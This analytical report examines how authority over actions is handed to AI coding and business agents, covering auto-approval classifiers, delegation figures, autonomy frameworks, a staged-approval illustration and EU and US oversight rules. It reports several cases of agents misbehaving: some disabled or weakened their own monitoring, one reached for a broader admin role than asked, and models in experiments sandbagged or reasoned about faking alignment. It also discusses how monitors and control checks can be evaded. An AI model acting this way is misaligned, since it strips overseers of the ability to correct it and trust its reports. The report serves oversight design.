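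Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and is not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. OpenAI relies on other methods for that risk, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

### How far does permission extend?

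People who give an agent a task rarely list everything it is allowed to do to complete it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)).

Anthropic's classifier made a related error when it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to a destructive step. In both cases the instruction was genuine, and the mistake was about how much it covered. Organizations have long set limits of this kind for employees. Someone allowed to pay invoices can't raise their own payment limit, even if doing so would speed up payment. An agent's authority to do a task should likewise exclude authority over the checks on that task. An organization can't rely on the agent to infer this, so it should put the monitoring where the agent can't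 change it.

The two companies' permission systems differ in how much a single approval covers. A Claude Code user who allows every command beginning with "python" has authorized almost any Python program for as long as the rule stands, although auto mode sets such rules aside while it is on. In Codex, a user who overrules Auto-review approves one exact action. According to OpenAI's documentation, the approval is good for one retry, doesn't extend to similar actions, and may still fail if the policy forbids users to override that kind of refusal. The narrower approval is more trouble for the user, but it leaves much less for an agent to misinterpret.

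### Approval moves to the plan and the finished work

People who no longer approve individual actions may still decide what the agent should do and whether to accept the result. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

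This division makes sense if users know their aims best and the agent knows the commands best. But the 70% probably overstates how much users controlled. When the agent offers two approaches and the user picks one, the user has made the decision, but the agent has excluded every other approach. Execution decisions can also have serious consequences, since one badly chosen command can destroy a database even when the user's plan is good.

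Users with more subject knowledge delegated more per instruction. An expert's message led to about 12 agent actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts also achieved verified success about twice as often. They may have been better at specifying the task, in which case they could safely give fewer approvals while the agent worked.

Several companies have people review the finished code. Two of them, Adobe and Nuro, do not need anyone to watch the agents work. Adobe uses agents in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers then review the completed changes. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight and has their changes ready for review by morning.

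An engineer who reviews the finished result sees the whole change, can run tests, and makes one considered decision instead of dozens of quick ones. But the review comes too late to prevent actions that took effect during the work, such as deleting a file or messaging a customer, so this kind of approval depends on the sandbox or the classifier to stop irreversible actions earlier.

Handing decisions to agents also creates more work for reviewers, as at Amazon. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes.

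### Payments, customer service and the surveys

Software was the easiest place to begin handing decisions to agents, because a program can often be tested before anyone depends on it. In the February study, Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

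About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, since the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, so people tend to stop doing it on the jobs that are hardest to check afterwards.

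Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. If a company could identify its agents' irreversible actions in advance, it could require approval for all of them and leave more than 99% of the agents' work uninterrupted.

In customer service, some agents were sorting incoming requests with little human direction. Such an agent decides which customers reach a person, much as the software in the Swedish mammography trial decided which scans got a second reader. If the agent wrongly sends a customer to an automated reply, the company may never record the mistake. Klarna responded by making sure customers could always ask for a person.

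The study found agents trading cryptocurrency with considerable independence, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. The Visa and Google schemes already let shoppers set limits in advance instead of approving every purchase.

Surveys suggest that in 2025 most managers were more cautious than Claude Code's users. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide in July 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, in *HBR*). Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or non-core work. 12% thought their risk and governance controls were fully in place.

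Companies were nevertheless adopting agents quickly. *From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a survey of 130 American business leaders by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that the share of organizations with deployed agents rose from 11% to 42% in six months. In the Harvard survey, only 9% had fully deployed agentic AI. The difference may come from the question, because a company with one agent answering routine emails has deployed an agent but has not fully deployed agentic AI.

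Both surveys are more than a year old, a long time for this technology. The automation firm Workato and Amazon's cloud division paid for the Harvard survey, and both have an interest in the answers. Surveys also record what leaders say about trust, and a company's policy can restrict agents while its engineers bypass the prompts. Settings and logs, like those behind the Claude Code figures, are better evidence of who actually decides.

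### What do people still approve inside the laboratories?

AI laboratories have delegated more to agents than most companies, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The figure doesn't measure who approves the code, so a company could report 90% whether its engineers read every line or none.

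Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research comes closer to measuring authority. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). In about 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

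"Under human supervision" can describe very different amounts of checking. In August, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic and made more than a billion decisions, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese report on the company's figures. Approving each decision in five seconds would have taken about 8,700 people working full time that month.

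Automated monitoring blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. That is fewer than 700 a day, so seven or eight people could study all of them at five minutes each. They would learn a lot about what the monitoring stops, but they wouldn't see the dangerous decisions it missed. As with the classifier, a low rate of blocks could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitoring rarely detects it when they do.

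People at Anthropic and OpenAI largely no longer approve each action an agent takes. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. At OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app by April 2026, measured by the amount of text processed. Anthropic describes one incident in which auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down about two thousand running processes and deleting hundreds of processors' worth of training work. Previously, an engineer would have had to notice the danger when asked to approve the action.

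People still read some of the agents' output but can't read all of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people use interactively. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents and by monitoring whole streams of work. In effect, they review a sample of the output, though probably not a random one.

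Human review of finished code had also become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change before it joins the main code. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). That is a useful gain, since the existing checks had missed all of those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

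OpenAI automatically reviews every code change too. It set its reviewer to raise fewer false alarms and accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them too often (OpenAI). This is the same trade-off as in the signal detection example. The setting is reasonable while the tool assists a human reviewer. If the human later stops reading, OpenAI would have reason to choose a setting that misses fewer bugs, since nobody would catch the ones the tool missed.

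People have kept the choice of research direction more firmly than any other decision, but Claude is getting better at part of it. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The researcher may be wrong, so a match doesn't prove that Claude chose well, and choosing a single step is much less than directing a research programme. But a researcher who finds the suggestions good will have less reason to work out each step independently, and could then lose real authority over the direction while still choosing the goal.

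Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's staff handed over more decisions to Claude Code as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 (Anthropic). This is consistent with trust following performance, although an AI model judged which sessions had succeeded.

OpenAI says it wants agents to earn the same permissions as employees. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that giving agents those permissions was not yet justified. They placed it in the "far future", which they defined in a footnote as possibly "as soon as late-2026".

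Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of AI-led research. This would let outsiders judge how much Anthropic's staff actually supervise. To meet the standard that American bank regulators set in 2011, however, the evaluators would also need enough influence to get changes made when they object.

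## How should authority be handed to AI agents in stages?

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves when their agents no longer needed a person's approval for each action. Researchers and companies have also proposed general schemes, which differ mainly in what an agent's authority depends on.

### User roles, risky tasks and the ability to step in

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy according to the user's role. Their example is an agent that a user asks to research the economic impact of generative AI.

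| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the research, and asks the agent for help, such as a summary |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and approves certain kinds of action |
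| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy, so developers can choose how much autonomy to give it, and a more capable model doesn't have to get more. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of tools as separate from the choice of autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator could do very little, even if it ran all day without supervision.

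Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it never exceeds that level, and the body would run its own tests. A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment would invalidate the certificate, although renewal after a minor update could be quick. The certificate could show that a level 4 agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request, a problem Feng and colleagues leave open. They also say that an agent with its own aims might exploit inattentive users to gain more autonomy.

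In one proposed test of an agent's level, evaluators would give the agent tasks without help, then add help until its success rate passed a threshold. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. But an agent may fail alone either because its developer made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough, and the test doesn't separate the two. Only the approval requirement is a deliberate limit, and the next update could make the agent good enough to succeed without help.

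*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own similar five-level scale for software work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the task instead, listing 11 characteristics that affect how to delegate it. Three match the cost formula closely. Criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility (how far somebody can undo it) determine the loss from an error. Verifiability (how easily somebody can check the result) affects both the catch rate and the cost of review. An agent could therefore draft an email freely but face stricter control before sending it. A company could accept a computer-checked proof from an agent it didn't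 trust, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. That number depends on the work, so a number that suits routine tasks could be dangerous for critical ones.

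Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*). It would instead focus on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. For long tasks, it suggests that users could approve a plan instead.

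The evidence on permission prompts supports the objection, but Anthropic's alternative is hard to verify. Patriot crews and the staff at Knight Capital could intervene in principle. A rule based on the ability to intervene would have to test whether people notice a problem and stop it in time. Otherwise, it could become as meaningless as the old military requirement for "positive human control".

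Schemes for handing authority to AI agents define levels of autonomy more often than numerical thresholds for moving between them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after a set number of blocked actions, but this rule only removes authority, and a new session starts in auto mode again by default. Utah's prescription pilot has numerical thresholds for giving the AI more authority, though its original agreement set no pass mark. A full scheme needs thresholds for both giving and removing authority.

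### An illustration: an agent that changes company software

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 changes to a company's software each working day. Ninety are routine, such as correcting a label, and a faulty one costs $2,000 to fix. Ten are risky because they affect payments, logins or customer data, and a faulty one costs $500,000. An engineer's time costs $120 an hour, and reviewing a change takes ten minutes if it is routine and an hour if it is risky.

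| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Write changes that nobody installs, for tasks that engineers are also doing | No serious fault in 300 changes |
| Approval of each change | Propose changes, which an engineer approves or rejects | At most four faults found in 1,000 routine changes |
| Approval of risky changes only | Install routine changes by itself, while engineers check 10% of them afterwards | No fault found in 500 risky changes, once the company releases them gradually |
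| Sampling review | Install most risky changes too, while engineers check a larger share of these than of routine ones | No further stage |

By the rule of three, 300 changes without a serious fault put the 95% upper bound on the serious-fault rate at about 1%. That is weak evidence, but it is enough for the second stage because an engineer will still read every change.

The cost formula sets the next threshold. Reviewing a routine change costs $20 and a fault costs $2,000, so review costs more than it saves once engineers find faults in fewer than 1% of changes. If they find four faults in 1,000 changes, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is just below 1%. The agent makes 1,000 routine changes in about 11 working days.

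Finding few faults can also mean that the engineers aren't looking, so the company should plant 100 known faults during this stage. If engineers catch 60 of them, the agent's true fault rate is probably below about 1.5%. If they catch only 10, the rate could be as high as 9%, and the company should improve the review before deciding whether to drop it.

Risky changes need far more evidence. If a faulty change would cost the company $500,000 and each review costs $120, the company would need 12,500 reviews without a fault, which would take five years. It would almost certainly have replaced the agent by then.

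The company can shorten this by making faults less expensive. Suppose it installs each risky change for 4% of customers first, and software reverses the change if something goes wrong. If the damage is proportional to the number of customers affected, a fault now costs $20,000. The company then needs only 500 clean reviews, which take 50 working days. This doesn't work for a change that permanently deletes records or exposes passwords, so a person should approve those at every stage.

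Several events should move the agent back down:

- **The supplier changes the model, or the company changes the agent's tools or instructions.** The agent goes back one stage until it passes a set of stored tasks and a new, shorter count of live changes.
- **Engineers find four or more faults among the 180 routine changes they check in four weeks.** Routine changes return to full approval.
- **A change that nobody approved causes a serious incident.** All changes of that kind return to approval.
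- **The agent tries to get around a check or hide an action.** Every copy returns to shadow mode while people investigate.

If engineers keep finding faults in 0.4% of routine changes, the second rule gives a false alarm about once in every 160 four-week periods. If that share rises to 4%, the rule detects the increase within four weeks about 93% of the time. The company should set all these rules in advance, because staff trying to repair a system may not consider whether to switch it off, as happened at Knight.

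Returning the agent to an earlier stage also requires enough reviewers. Approving every change takes 25 hours of engineers' time a day, compared with 11.5 hours at the third stage. If the company reassigns the engineers it no longer needs, it can still restore full approval by limiting the agent to as many changes as the remaining engineers have time to read.

No record should earn the agent certain powers:

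- changing its own permissions or spending limits
- altering its monitoring, its logs or the tests that determine its stage
- deciding which changes count as risky
- approving its own changes or choosing who reviews them
- giving another agent more authority than it has
- deleting the backups needed to undo its work

The company should use access controls, instead of relying on instructions, to block any power that would let an agent destroy the evidence of its mistakes or the means of correcting them. Anthropic describes a case in which somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch, but access controls that kept the agent from assigning that role would have worked even if the classifier had missed it.

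### Which older lessons carry over

Software that reads mammograms has one task, while the agent in the illustration might correct a label in the morning and rewrite a payment function in the afternoon. A good record still applies only to the conditions that produced it, and this matters more for an agent because its conditions change more often. Medicine's practice of authorizing one defined task at a time is harder to copy, since much of an agent's value comes from doing work that nobody listed beforehand. But a company can still define narrowly which files, accounts and tools the agent may use.

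An agent's track record still applies only to the version that produced it, and versions change more often because editing an agent's instructions or connecting a new tool can also change its behaviour. Agents are updated too frequently for the long initial trials used in medicine. In the illustration, even 50 working days would take up most of the three months between updates, so the company would have to carry over some of the old record and rerun stored tasks on each new version.

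When one loan officer makes a mistake, the bank has little reason to doubt the others. But when one copy of an AI agent makes a mistake, every copy with the same instructions is likely to make it in the same situation. The older lesson about programs that fail together therefore still applies. Instead of judging each copy separately, as it would human workers, a company that demotes one should demote them all. Limits must also cover the whole group. If 1,000 copies each have a $1,000 spending limit, one shared mistake could cost $1 million without any copy exceeding its limit.

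An AI agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a credit-scoring program gives an applicant the same score whether or not anyone is checking. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, deliberately underperformed on tests, or reasoned about pretending to share their trainers' goals. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but the possibility that some do weakens the older assumption that good behaviour in shadow mode predicts good behaviour afterwards.

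The worst case for factory sampling is a process that fails only when full inspection stops. An AI agent with its own aims could behave almost this way if it knew which stage it was in. Random sampling of real work is still useful as long as the agent can't tell which changes engineers will check. For the same reason, shadow mode should look exactly like live work to the agent.

**Checking by other AI systems.** Anthropic's classifier did not get worse during long sessions, so the lesson about fatigue doesn't apply to an AI reviewer, but the reviewer still needs to be independent of the agent it checks. Suppose 1% of an agent's changes are faulty and a second AI catches 90% of the faults, so that 0.1% of changes remain faulty. If the two systems share a blind spot that covers half the faults, and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest, 0.55% of changes remain faulty. A company can look for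 shared blind spots by having people write the planted faults and check a sample of the changes the AI reviewer passed.

In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can pass through several of them unquestioned if each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a clear rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person. Utah's software similarly had to refer conflicting answers to a doctor, but each patient dealt with one AI service and one set of referral rules.

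### Is a good record enough?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that "the latitude granted to models in practice lags behind what they can handle", but the comparison behind this claim is a weak argument for giving agents more freedom. According to jc-aiwiki, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about five hours with 50% success, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The two numbers measure different things, task difficulty and elapsed time, and few companies would leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time.

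The better argument is that waiting also does harm. A patient may go without medicine because nobody has time to sign the renewal, and an approval step that catches 5% of errors also delays every correct action. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, each month of delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a machine's mistake.

Some people would keep humans in charge of certain decisions even if machines would make better ones. They may believe that a decision is legitimate only if it is made by someone the public can remove from office, or that people who stop deciding will lose the ability to understand and correct the system. A lower error rate doesn't resolve the first objection, and it strengthens the second because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails.

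This disagreement became public among AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

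Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that companies might need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors without adequate human supervision.

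Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). OpenAI's Auto-review partly supports this charge, since it replaces human approval much as Anthropic's auto mode does. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address the earlier remarks.

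The two sides' stated positions are closer than the dispute suggests. All three companies are automating complex work, and their leaders all say that people should remain in control of society. The hard cases are tasks that are also acts of government. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program exercised state power by doing the apparently narrow task of calculating debts. Amodei's distinction doesn't settle who should make decisions like these.

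A staged scheme can show that a system makes few enough errors for a company or government to drop a check, but it can't settle which choices should belong to people whatever the evidence. Whoever runs the scheme must decide that first. A company might let an agent install payment software after 500 clean reviews and still require a manager to decide whom to dismiss, because employees are entitled to an answer from someone responsible for the decision.

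### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act puts some of these limits into law. *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. An agent that only maintains a company's internal software would usually not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Under the text reproduced in humanoversaight's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and intervene or halt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

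The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the text published by DATUREX GmbH. If each person independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch 75%, but they would catch fewer if the same misleading image fooled both. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, where people can lose their liberty because of a false match.

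Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address bias caused by a system's design or the setting where people use it. In the experiments on reviewers, training and warnings did not prevent the bias. A company that measured the share of errors its reviewers catch would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one that showed them a warning.

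These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

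### What six American companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters reported the first deadlines in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each must also announce by then how it will introduce controls, including ones to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

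Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The published commitments don't specify which decisions an agent may make or what evidence a company needs before it stops requiring a human approval. An auditor could still ask for that evidence, test whether reviewers catch planted faults, and check that agents can't change their own monitoring. But an auditor could instead confirm only that the controls exist, as Knight Capital's reviews mostly did.
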